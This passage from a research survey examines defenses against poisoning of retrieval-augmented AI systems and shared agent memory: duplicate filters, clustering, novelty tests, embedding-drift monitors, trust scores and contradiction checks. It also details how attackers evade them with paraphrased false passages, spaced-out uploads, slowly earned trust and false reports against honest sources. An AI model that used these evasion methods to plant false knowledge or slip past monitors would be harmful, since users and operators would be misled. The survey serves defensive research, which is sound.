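Raja assigned each of 20,000 claims from physics textbooks to a simulated path through one of two text extractors and one of two language models. These four narrators introduced errors such as changed digits, reversed signs and missing negations at rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%. The system graded the narrators by auditing some of the claims, and Raja then tested it on the remaining 14,001.

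As the rule requires, it withheld 4,057 claims because a rejected narrator had handled them. Most of these claims were probably accurate, since the narrator corrupted only 15% of what it processed.

The system recovered the expected grades of three narrators but never graded the fourth, which had the highest error rate. Raja attributes this to a lack of audited claims from that narrator in each subject. This is a little puzzling, because Raja also states that the assignment was uniformly random, which should have given each text extractor about half of the claims. Still, a system that grades narrators separately by subject will need more evidence, and a rarely used source could stay ungraded for a long time.

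None of the claims the system gave users contained an inserted error, but it gave them only 4.8% of the claims in the main comparison. The contradiction checker relied mainly on shared words and was inconclusive on most sentences, so the system held them for review. Looser grading rules raised the share to 10%, but the system then recovered fewer of the narrators' grades. Raja therefore could not compare the system's error rate with a simpler method's at the same coverage, and does not claim that the system performs better.

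#### Three collections for testing corroboration

Hadith scholars could raise the grade of a weak chain if an independent chain carried the same report. Raja includes this rule, with the condition that at least one supporting chain must be reasonably good, and tested it on three other collections:

| Collection | How the system matched claims | Upgrades / pairs tested | Cases that should not be upgraded |
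|---|---|---|---|
| 12 article introductions | Identical text | 68 / 136 | Not tested |
| 30 pairs of articles from English and Simple English Wikipedia | Similar meaning | 603 / 603 | 8 of 8 correctly refused |
| Two physics textbooks by different authors | Similar meaning | 104 / 104 | Not tested |

The textbooks are the best test of independence. Simple English Wikipedia often simplifies articles from the main English version, so many pairs in the second collection may share a source. Raja also created the weak chains artificially by giving a low grade to a program that had processed good text. The results show that the rule works as designed on reliable sources, but not that it can distinguish true claims from coordinated false ones.

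The program treats two chains as independent if they share no narrator, language model family or original source, so it would miss any other connection between them. Raja's framework does not cover collusion between dishonest participants or cryptographic proof that the recorded chain is genuine.

### What a short record indicates, and a long one

Shallow provenance is less useful as a warning when more clean passages share it. In Karunanidhi's second test, all of the poisoned memories were untrusted, but so were about 19% of the clean ones. Flagging every untrusted memory would catch all of the poisoned ones, but only about 6% of the flagged memories would be poisoned. The untrusted label multiplies the odds that a memory is poisoned by about 5.3, but those odds were very low to begin with.

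In other collections, a missing record of origin would be much weaker evidence of manipulation. More than 99% of the news photographs in IPTC's November survey lacked a signed record. Even if every manipulated image lacked one too, its absence would raise the odds of manipulation by less than 1%. A missing record is more informative in a company's policy archive, where nearly every genuine document should have one.

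Shallow provenance therefore leaves a claim's origin uncertain, but it may be only weak evidence that the claim is false. A deep record confirms only that each version derives from the one before it. If an employee with the right access changes the refund limit in the policy itself, the help article will correctly cite the policy, and the policy will correctly show that an approved account edited it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues saw a similar failure when agents accepted false properties in database entries whose recorded origin was correct. The retailer could trace the 180-day limit to that employee's edit, but would then have to ask the legal department whether anyone had agreed to it.

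## Experiments on source convergence

The retailer's six false refund passages came through three channels, so no single origin label would have linked them. However, they all made the same claim and appeared within one week. Researchers have tested several ways of detecting such agreement, but almost always in a fixed set of passages, without measuring how quickly the agreement arose.

### Four ways to measure agreement

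The simplest measure is token overlap, also called Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct words in two passages, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"Returns are accepted for 180 days" and "Customers have 180 days to send an item back" make the same claim but share only two of 13 distinct words, a word overlap of 0.15. Embedding similarity should rate them as much closer. A third method, clustering, groups the passages retrieved for a question by embedding similarity to find any group that is unusually tight.

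The fourth is to count how many sources make a claim and track the number over time. Only this one can measure a sudden rise in agreement, and no study appears to have tested it as a detector of poisoning. In the closest study, Metales and colleagues simulated reports arriving over 30 days and tried rules that accept a claim after a certain number of reports, but the rules ignored the time between reports. The researchers suggest that timing might expose copies that follow their original within hours, but they did not test this.

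### Paraphrased groups and duplicate filters

In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) tested whether filters for near-duplicates can find a coordinated group of false passages. For each question, a language model wrote six passages supporting the same wrong answer in different words. A second model rejected groups whose passages did not support that answer well enough, which left groups for 2,982 questions. For comparison, Lee and Kim made groups of six nearly identical passages. They ran the filters on 500 questions.

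| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Paraphrased groups caught | Harmless same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The result for token overlap is 0% partly because the researchers kept only groups whose passages overlapped by no more than 0.60. It still shows that an attacker can keep overlap that low without much trouble. The embedding filter catches most paraphrased groups at a threshold of 0.95, which looks like a reasonable compromise.

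However, the last two columns use different units. Lee and Kim count detections per group of six and false alarms per pair, and a group of six contains 15 pairs. Suppose a monitor flags any group with at least one pair above 0.95. If each harmless pair had an independent 1.8% chance of passing that threshold, the monitor would flag about 24% of harmless groups. Real pairs are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be several times 1.8%. Company documents might trigger more false alarms, because they tend to resemble each other more than web pages do.

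#### What paraphrasing does to the answer

Lee and Kim then gave a reader model, Qwen2.5-72B, ten passages for each of the 500 questions. Six were false, two supported the correct answer and two were filler.

| Model's response | Six near-identical passages | Six paraphrased passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Declined to answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
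| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Paraphrasing raised the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4) but did not make the model wrong more often. The model also gave few correct answers when the passages were near-identical, but it mostly declined to answer or gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's. A defender who measured only attack success would therefore conclude that near-identical passages were almost harmless.

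The increase from 4.0% to 22.8% comes from one model and one fixed mix of passages, and Lee and Kim chose the near-identical groups as an extreme case. With the paraphrased groups, four other models gave the attacker's answer in 16% to 22% of cases. These rates are far below those of Zou and colleagues, probably because two correct passages were always present and Lee and Kim counted only exact matches. Lee and Kim also checked 100 groups by hand, and only 76 met their strict standard for supporting the false answer.

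### Telling a rewrite from separate reporting

Bara proved that no method can always recognize a shared origin from text, but some methods do much better than others. The duplicate detector used by Metales and colleagues linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. It linked none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten, and none of the rewrites by two other models.

They therefore tried a test based on the idea that a rewrite keeps the names and numbers of the original, while a second journalist usually finds new ones. If $E(o)$ is the set of names, dates, amounts and quotations in the earlier report and $E(r)$ the set in the later one, the novelty of the later report is

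$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

which is the share of its items that the earlier report lacks. The test treats a report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

The test detected between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When the researchers told one model to add a few invented details, detection fell from 91% to 74%. The test also missed most ordinary reuse. It detected only 11 of 63 pairs in which journalists had drawn on the same source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

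The method may suit news better than company documents. A short passage about refunds might contain only one such item, the number of days. Any two passages giving the same number would then look like copies, even if they came from separate checks of the policy.

### How models weigh repeated claims

Convergence matters partly because a model may treat agreement among sources as confirmation. Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the truth. The table shows the share of claims the models accepted.

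| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Ten identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical, labeled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models were far more likely to believe a claim after three identical reports than after one, although ten were less persuasive than three. For the Gemini models, the increase from one report to three was not statistically significant. A label saying that the reports all reprinted one story hardly affected the smaller models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim with that label, including true ones. It had accepted 64% of false claims from a single unlabeled report, so it seems to have treated the label as a warning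 instead of counting the three reports as one.

In another study, copies had almost no effect on accuracy. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four models questions about fictional events and supplied up to five documents, each with enough information to answer. Llama 3.1 8B got 72.6% right with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, 71.6% with five paraphrases, and 87.8% with five documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post. The other models also gained from varied documents, and none gained consistently from copies.

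These results are easier to reconcile because the tasks differ. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, nothing contradicted the documents, and the model only had to find a fact. If it overlooks the fact in one document, it may also overlook it in an exact copy. Metales and colleagues asked whether a claim was true, a task in which repetition can act as evidence.

#### Do models discount exact repeats?

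Even studies of persuasion differ in their results. Lee and Kim's near-identical passages rarely produced the attacker's answer, which suggests that their model gave little weight to repetition. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) also found a form of discounting. Across 12 models and more than ten million trials, successive pieces of evidence moved a model's answer by less than the sum of their separate effects.

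Against this, Ross and colleagues cite Schuster, Gautam and Markert, who found that exact repetition from one source swayed models as much as agreement among several. They also cite the GroupQA experiment, in which paraphrased repetition changed a model's position more readily than the same number of distinct documents did.

The apparent source of each copy may explain some of the disagreement. When Metales and colleagues attributed all three identical reports to one outlet instead of three, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Opposing evidence could also matter. Lee and Kim's model had two correct passages to compare with the copies, while the judges in the other experiment had no contradicting evidence.

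Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, avoided such ambiguity by building problems with exact answers. In each problem, two sources issued three reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source and told the model its value. They then calculated how much weight three agreeing reports from one source should receive.

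| Correlation | Correct weight, in independent reports | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (no new information) | 1 | Not listed here | 2.91 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5 at the two middle levels. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three reports with no independent information almost as three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna generally gave the reports too little weight.

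Instructing the model to count each source once improved Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates when the reports from one source were fully dependent, but worsened them when the reports were independent. It also worsened the estimates of the two most accurate models in the independent case, because they followed the instruction and discarded useful evidence. Shao and colleagues conclude that the instruction's value depends on how the model weighed the reports before receiving it.

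A model that handles these problems well may still fail on real documents, where it isn't told how correlated the sources are. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examined medical publications on the same clinical trial. Models gave them too much weight as evidence, even though they could recognize in a separate task that the publications shared a trial.

### Deleting agreement or relying on it

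Some defenses treat agreement among passages as a sign of poisoning, though others take it as evidence of truth. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach, dividing the retrieved passages into two groups by embedding and discarding a group that is suspiciously dense. It first compares the wording within the group to avoid discarding clean passages along with a single false one. The reader model then writes out its internal knowledge about the question and uses this to resolve conflicts among the remaining passages. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also assumes that poisoned passages resemble each other and removes documents that cluster too tightly.

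*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that relies on agreement between answers drawn from different passages. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a false passage cannot affect the answers from the others. In one version, a program extracts keywords from these answers and keeps those that occur often enough. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

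For short factual questions, a keyword must occur in at least

$$\mu = \min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

of the $n$ answers in which the model did not say it lacked the information. If all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword needs two occurrences, and a single poisoned passage cannot introduce a false one. Two poisoned passages can. If only five passages yield an answer, the threshold falls to one, and a single false passage is enough.

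With this design, Xiang and colleagues could prove for some questions that the system would answer correctly whatever text an attacker put in one of the ten passages. On 100 questions about recent news, Mistral 7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the proof held for 38%. Across three kinds of task, two known attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with over 90% for some undefended systems. The researchers note that a system can answer correctly from the passages alone only if useful clean passages outnumber poisoned ones.

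#### A later test of both systems

Zhou and colleagues compared the two systems on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the share of retrieved passages that were poisoned. The lowest share corresponds to one poisoned passage. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Share of poison | No defense | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
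| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

RobustRAG became steadily weaker as poison increased, as expected from its design. It also took about 12 times as long to run as an undefended system and was less accurate on clean passages (61% compared with 71%). On HotpotQA, where questions often require facts from several documents, accuracy fell from 71% to 54%. Answering from one passage at a time probably makes such questions harder.

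TrustRAG's clustering worked well when at least two passages were poisoned. Even when every passage was poisoned, the model with clustering alone answered 67% of questions correctly, close to the 70% it achieved without retrieval. Since there was no clean text to find, clustering had presumably removed most of the passages, and the model had answered from its training. TrustRAG's second stage also depends on what the model learned in training, which would not include the retailer's refund limit.

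Zhou and colleagues also varied the meaning, logic and style of the poisoned passages, and the attack then succeeded at most 9% of the time. This test used both stages, so it does not show that clustering alone can find varied passages.

Neither system would clearly help in the refund example. If the retriever returned all ten passages about the refund window, both "180" and "30" would pass RobustRAG's threshold, and the model would have to choose between them. A clustering filter might discard the wrong group, because the four genuine passages come from one policy and may well resemble each other more than the six false ones do.

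#### Keeping one report from each group of copies

Metales and colleagues tried a less drastic approach, removing copies before the model judged a claim but keeping the earliest report. They tested this by inserting true and false claims into real news articles and using both the duplicate detector and the novelty test to find copies. The table shows how many false claims phi4 accepted.

| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per group of copies |
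|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Machine rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two coordinated sources with no copying | 62% | 61% |

The share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 lost 10 points, because it had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well. The result for reprints is somewhat inflated, since the researchers had chosen those articles using the same duplicate detector. The last row shows a more serious limitation, which is that the method has no copied text to find when two people agree on a false claim and write about it separately.

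Counting alone did much worse. In the simulated 30-day stream, a rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied false claim and only 25% of the true ones. Requiring two groups that the detector classified as separate still let in 57% of copied false claims. The detector missed 8% of copies, and a single missed copy counted as a second source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one was $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57%.

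### A lone false passage and a true story

A single false passage has no other false passages to converge with, and the single-passage attacks described earlier show that one can be enough. Clustering was accordingly weak in the first row of the TrustRAG comparison, where it reduced the attack success rate only from 73% to 50%. With GPT-4o as the reader model, it reduced the rate from 39% to 35% on Natural Questions and not at all on MS MARCO. RobustRAG suits this case better if enough clean passages answer the question. A private or newly added fact may appear in only one clean passage, which would get no more votes than the false one.

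A true story that many outlets report at once can resemble poisoning, because the claim is new, the number of sources rises within hours, and the reports are similar. Metales and colleagues found that independent reports of the same event had median similarities between 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the embedding model, compared with 0.89 to 0.98 for machine rewrites. These ranges overlap so much that a filter strict enough to remove rewritten poison could also remove independent reports that confirm a true claim.

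The novelty test separates independent reports from machine rewrites much better, but whether a report is copied does not determine whether it is true. A news agency's accurate story may appear in 30 newspapers with the same names and numbers. The test would correctly treat these as copies, and a monitor that took copying as a sign of poisoning would raise a false alarm. Keeping one report preserves the story but does not show whether it is true.

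Measuring how quickly sources converge on a claim might help if planted claims spread differently from real news, but no one has compared the two. An attacker who controls when passages appear could also add them over several months, or during the surge of coverage after a real event. Researchers could test the measure by inserting false claims into a dated news collection at different speeds and recording how often a monitor mistakes them for true stories.

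## Experiments on drift in embeddings and trust scores

An attacker who adds false passages slowly can avoid a sudden rise in agreement but may still cause a gradual change. "Trust-embedding drift" could refer to drift in passage embeddings, drift in trust scores, or changes in the vector a neural network has learned to represent a source's credibility.

Experiments support using trust scores to detect when a source turns malicious, but that evidence comes from synthetic data. Embeddings and learned credibility have helped researchers find individual poisoned passages, but no published experiment appears to have used changes in either as a warning.

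### Measuring movement in embeddings

The simplest measure uses a centroid, the average of a set of embeddings. A monitor can check how far an item lies from the centroid or how far the centroid has moved. CADE, a malware drift detector described in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), measures a new program's distance from the centroid of a known class and calculates the median distance for that class.

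A few passages barely move the centroid of a whole knowledge base. Suppose the retailer has 20,000 passages and adds the six false ones, each at a distance of 1 from the centroid of the existing passages. The centroid moves by at most 6/20,006, or about 0.0003. Adding 500 ordinary passages on random subjects in the same week would typically move it by about 0.001.

A monitor that averages only the ten passages retrieved for the refund question is much more sensitive. If false passages replace six of the ten, each 0.3 away from the passage it replaces, the average can move by up to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. That is 600 times as far, even though the false passages are quite similar to the text they replace.

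Averages can also miss a change. Six near-copies and six varied passages might have the same centroid, although the copies are much closer together. A two-sample test asks whether two sets plausibly come from the same distribution. One such test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a similarity function $k$ to compare a baseline set $X$ with a new set $Y$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(X,X)} + \overline{k(Y,Y)} - 2\,\overline{k(X,Y)}$$

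Each bar denotes an average over pairs. The result is large when passages resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. The monitor can test whether it is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the passages between the two sets many times and recalculating it each time. With only ten passages in each set, the test will miss many small changes. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) also warns that the result depends on how the samples are represented, so two embedding models could lead to different conclusions.

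For gradual changes, a monitor can use a running-sum test called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). If $x_t$ is this week's distance from the baseline, $\mu$ the normal distance and $a$ an allowance for noise, the running sum is

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - a)$$

Suppose that $\mu$ and $a$ are both 0.02 and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 0.10. An attacker adds one of the six refund passages each week, so the weekly distance is 0.03, then 0.06, 0.09, 0.12 and so on. The running sum is 0, 0.02, 0.07 and then 0.15, which triggers the alarm in the fourth week. A fixed limit of 0.15 on the weekly distance would not trigger it until the sixth week. But if the attacker stops after one passage, the distance stays at 0.03 and the sum never rises above zero. No study appears to have tested CUSUM on a poisoned knowledge base.

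### Local changes with and without an attack

Even a sensitive measure has to distinguish an attack from harmless causes of drift, such as new subject matter. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, measured each document's distance from its collection's centroid and several other possible signs of poisoning. The poisoned documents contained instructions for breaching security. Their vocabulary stood out among Wikipedia articles but was normal on a security forum, and the difficulty of detecting them differed by a factor of 13 to 62 between the two collections.

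In Thornton's tests, the most consistent signal was the share of a document's retrievals, across all the test questions, that came from sensitive ones. The comparison used just nine attacks per collection, and Thornton describes it as exploratory.

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) argue that no check on embeddings at intake can reliably stop a coordinated attack. They placed ten documents around a target question in a collection of 100,000. Each document looked unremarkable by itself, but together they took all ten places in the results. When the researchers wrote the attack as ordinary text, the reader model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions.

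A check for unusually similar documents arriving together caught every attack whose ten documents were tightly clustered. Spacing the documents somewhat further apart defeated the check, but they were still retrieved. The attack then looked like a legitimate upload on a narrow subject. The best classifier that Pathak and Sharma trained on features available at intake caught only 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

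A detector that also observed demand for the target question caught all the attacks at the same false-positive rate. Demand becomes visible only when people start searching, so this detector cannot flag documents at intake. It might also raise a false alarm when a company publishes several genuine documents about a popular question, as the retailer would if it really changed its refund policy.

### The direction of a poisoned passage

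*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) examines the direction in which poisoned passages differ from a question. Its attack copies a question and appends other text, such as invented personal data or a false diagnosis. Across 225 combinations of medical collections, retrievers, question sets and appended text, the poisoned passage ranked in the top two for 58% to 100% of the questions.

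The attack works because the appended text changes the embedding mostly at right angles to the question. If $f(q)$ is the embedding of the question and $f(q \oplus p)$ that of the question followed by text $p$, then

$$f(q \oplus p) \approx f(q) + v, \qquad v \cdot f(q) \approx 0$$

The retrievers score a passage by multiplying its embedding with the question's, number by number, and adding up the results. A shift $v$ at right angles to the question adds almost nothing to this score, so the poisoned passage scores nearly as high as the question would against itself. With the retriever Contriever, genuine passages were about 70 degrees away from their questions and scored only about 15% to 28% as high as the questions did against themselves.

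This difference suggested a detector. The defender first collects clean passages for the questions to be protected, called the anchor set, and calculates their centroid $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The score of a new passage with embedding $x$ is

$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to movement in directions where clean passages hardly vary. For example, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score if the standard deviation in that direction is 1, but adds 25 if it is 0.1. Embeddings have so many dimensions that the estimated covariance can be unstable, so the researchers blend it with a matrix that treats all directions equally.

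The detector flags a passage if its score exceeds that of 95% of the anchor set. Xian and colleagues report that it caught over 98% of the poisoned passages in experiments on medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and about two million PubMed abstracts. It also caught more than 95% of passages made with PoisonedRAG. Checking only the length of the embedding vector worked about as well as the detector with Contriever, but caught fewer than half of the poisoned passages with the other two retrievers.

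The cutoff implies that the detector will wrongly flag roughly 5% of clean passages, even if they closely resemble the anchor set. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the users' questions, and the attack remained fairly effective, but this tested the attack and not the detector. The method compares passages with a fixed set of clean ones, so it does not measure drift over time.

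#### A test of a related detector

The attacks in these experiments all copied the question into the poisoned passage, which might have made the poison easier to detect. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that at least 8 of 21 published evaluations of RAG defenses used poison that contained a copied question. When they removed the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else, the retriever still found 93% of the passages, but a filter based on the text and its similarity to the question missed 76%, up from 19%.

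Kumar and Sahaym tested Directional Relative Shift (DRS), which detects shifts in directions where clean embeddings vary little. They set its threshold to flag 1% of clean passages. They did not test the Mahalanobis detector, which is similar.

| Poisoned passages | Poison missed | Clean passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 70.0% | 3.5% |
| Legal | 81.6% | 12.8% |
| Financial | 83.3% | 9.4% |
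| Natural Questions, with the question copied | 85.4% | 15.4% |
| Natural Questions, without the copied question | 93.0% | 16.4% |

On Natural Questions, DRS flagged a larger share of clean passages than poisoned ones. Adding ordinary medical text to the poisoned medical passages raised the share that DRS missed from 70.0% to 98.8%. These results come from the researchers' own version of DRS, one embedding model and 40 questions per collection. The Mahalanobis detector might not fail in the same way, but its high detection rates need a similar test before an operator relies on them.

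The false refund passages would be hard for either detector to catch, because a passage that gives the wrong number of days but otherwise reads like the genuine policy may have an almost identical embedding.

### Trust scores based on behavior

A trust score can reflect a source's past behavior, even if its latest passage looks normal. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a memory system in which several AI agents share notes stored on one computer. The system raises an agent's score for consistent behavior and lowers it for contradictory notes, flagged content or sudden bursts of writing. When the score falls below 0.3, the agent can no longer add or delete notes.

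The published update rule starts every agent at a trust score of 1. After each signal, the score changes from $t_i$ to

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \frac{\delta}{1 + 0.01\,n}$$

where $n$ is the number of signals recorded so far and $\delta$ is the size of the new one. Consistent writing has a $\delta$ of +0.01 and a contradictory note has one of −0.02. After 100 signals, each new one has half its original effect.

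Every note also has four provenance fields: which agent created it, which protocol it arrived through, the agent's trust score at the time, and a list of later changes with their times and authors. An operator who discovers a malicious agent can therefore find everything it wrote.

Bhardwaj simulated a "sleeper" agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then added contradictory notes for another 100. Its trust score fell by 72%, from 0.902 to 0.249. Agents that always behaved well finished at about 0.945 and none lost access, while an agent that was malicious from the start finished at 0.048. However, the test calculated each score as the share of good evidence in the agent's record, including a small amount assumed at the start, instead of using the published update rule. Each agent started at 0.667.

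#### How much poison gets through

Bhardwaj doesn't report how many false notes the sleeper stored before the system blocked it, but the scores allow a rough estimate. If all good operations have the same fixed weight, and all bad operations have another, the sleeper would have crossed the 0.3 threshold on about its 77th false note. The same weights would give an honest agent a final score of 0.943, close to the reported 0.945, so the assumption seems reasonable. At five passages per question, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments, 77 notes would be enough to target 15 questions.

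The published update rule would not have done better. Assuming that trust cannot exceed 1 and the system recognizes every false note as contradictory, a new agent could write about 42 false notes before losing access. After 100 good operations it could write 84, and after 1,000, about 460. The rule reduces the effect of new signals to keep scores stable, which also lets an attacker who waits longer do more damage.

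Blocking the agent does not remove the notes it has already written. The earliest notes would also have a recorded trust score of about 0.9, because that was the agent's score when it wrote them.

The drop in trust also depends on something else detecting the false notes. Karunanidhi's 360 false memories all passed content screening, and an agent that wrote such memories would lose trust only if the system detected that they contradicted existing ones. A falling score can therefore help the system stop an agent that is caught repeatedly, but it cannot reveal a false statement that has not been detected.

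### Credibility learned by a neural network

*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecureCollaRAG, a system that is trained to assess documents by comparing what several sources return for the same question. Each source supplies up to five documents, and the system builds a graph that links documents with similar content and categories. A graph neural network, which combines information about each document with information about its neighbors, then gives every document a credibility score between 0 and 1.

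The network considers 12 features, including a document's length, keywords, emotional tone and number of links. It also receives the source's current and previous reliability scores, which a trained component converts into a learned representation. If a document's credibility is uncertain, a language model checks it against common sense and the network scores it again. The system discards documents with low scores and updates the reliability $\varrho$ of each source:

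$$\varrho_{t+1} = \beta\,\varrho_t + (1-\beta)\,\bar{C}_t$$

Here $\bar{C}_t$ is the average credibility of the source's latest documents, and $\beta$ determines how slowly its reliability changes.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three reader models. The table shows attack success rates for DeepSeek-V3 when malicious sources were in the minority. The tampering attack makes varied changes to genuine documents so that the altered documents do not form an obvious cluster.

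| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, no defense | PoisonedRAG, SecureCollaRAG | Tampering, no defense | Tampering, SecureCollaRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes | 78.8% | 5.2% | 32.1% | 5.7% |
| Finance | 93.1% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 6.1% |
| Natural Questions | 72.9% | 16.1% | 65.0% | 27.1% |
| HotpotQA | 50.5% | 12.4% | 58.1% | 23.0% |

SecureCollaRAG had the lowest attack success rate in 32 of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and attack. These rates count every answer that a language model judged incorrect, so they include ordinary mistakes and are not directly comparable with rates based on the attacker's chosen answer.

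The source scores also separated honest from malicious sources. On the medical notes, honest sources averaged 0.885 and malicious ones 0.018 under PoisonedRAG. Under the tampering attack, the averages were closer, at 0.818 and 0.287. This is good evidence that learned credibility can help filter poison, but the training data included the same tampering method, so an unfamiliar attack might be harder to recognize.

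The design assumes that malicious sources are a minority and act independently. The refund attack violates the second assumption, because one person wrote all six passages, and it may also violate the first. If the false passages outnumber the genuine ones and agree with each other, a system that treats majority support as a sign of credibility may lower the honest source's score.

Wang and colleagues did not test a source that behaves well before it turns malicious. If $\beta$ were 0.9, a source with a reliability of 0.885 that began sending documents with an average credibility of 0.018 would fall below 0.5 after six rounds. Unlike in SuperLocalMemory, a longer period of good behavior would not extend this delay much, because old evidence fades at a constant rate. The delay could be longer in practice, since the network uses a source's reliability to judge its next documents. A source that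 resumed good behavior would also recover quickly.

### Gaining trust slowly and discrediting honest sources

Kumar and Sahaym examined these strategies in a simulation where reviewers judged a source's passages as poisoned or clean. The trust score fell more easily than it rose, because good behavior lost weight in the score four times as fast as bad behavior. This also limited the benefit of waiting, since after about 150 clean passages, further ones would add very little trust.

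Even so, with an initial estimate of the poisoning rate of 34.3%, a source with a long clean record could deliver 19 passages that reviewers judged as poisoned before its score fell back to that of a new source. With an initial estimate of 5%, it could deliver only three. Both counts include only reviewed passages, so the total number of poisoned passages could be much larger.

An attacker could also mix poisoned and clean passages indefinitely. If reviewers judge a share $p$ of a source's passages as poisoned, the system's long-run estimate of the chance that its next passage is poisoned is

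$$\pi_\infty = \frac{4p}{1 + 3p}$$

The source remains more trusted than a new one as long as this estimate is below the initial expectation. Up to 11.5% of its passages can therefore be poisoned if the initial expectation is 34.3%, and up to 1.3% if it is 5%.

An honest source faces the same limits if reviewers mistakenly judge its passages as poisoned. Suppose the retailer lowers a source's score each time a customer reports an error, without checking the report. An attacker could then lower the honest source's score by reporting its genuine 30-day passages as wrong. With the higher initial expectation, false reports against 12 of every 100 passages would eventually leave the honest source less trusted than a new one.

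## Experiments on contradiction rates

A trust score can fall only after someone or something finds fault with a source's passages. In SuperLocalMemory, one such fault was contradicting existing notes. The refund attack would produce many such contradictions, since it raised the contradiction rate from zero to 38%. Researchers have developed fairly accurate ways to find conflicting text, but have mostly tested them on natural disagreements or on conflicts written for the test. An attacker can also write false passages that hardly conflict with anything.

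### Finding conflicting claims

A checker first splits the text into claims that make sense by themselves. "Customers have 30 days to return a product, and shipping is free" contains two. Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4o split 10,000 blocks of Wikipedia text into 89,300 claims, and a filter kept the 1,880 that seemed most likely to contradict something. People then compared these with the original paragraphs and kept only 955 as faithful. Mistakes in splitting can therefore look like contradictions in the knowledge base.

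The checker then retrieves related text for each claim. Ordinary embedding search isn't ideal for finding contradictions because it favors passages that restate the claim. *SparseCL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained embeddings in which two contradictory sentences differ sharply in a few numbers and hardly at all in the rest, then ranked passages by both this pattern and ordinary similarity. On contradictions that GPT-4 had written for the HotpotQA collection, this raised a ranking score from about 0.60 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. On real debate arguments, the score for the same embedding model rose only from 0.73 to 0.80.

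Finally, a natural language inference classifier decides whether each retrieved passage supports the claim, conflicts with it or does neither. A claim counts as contradictory if even one passage conflicts with it, so small error rates add up. If the classifier compares each claim with 20 passages and wrongly reports a conflict for 1% of them, it will flag about 18% of consistent claims, assuming the errors are independent.

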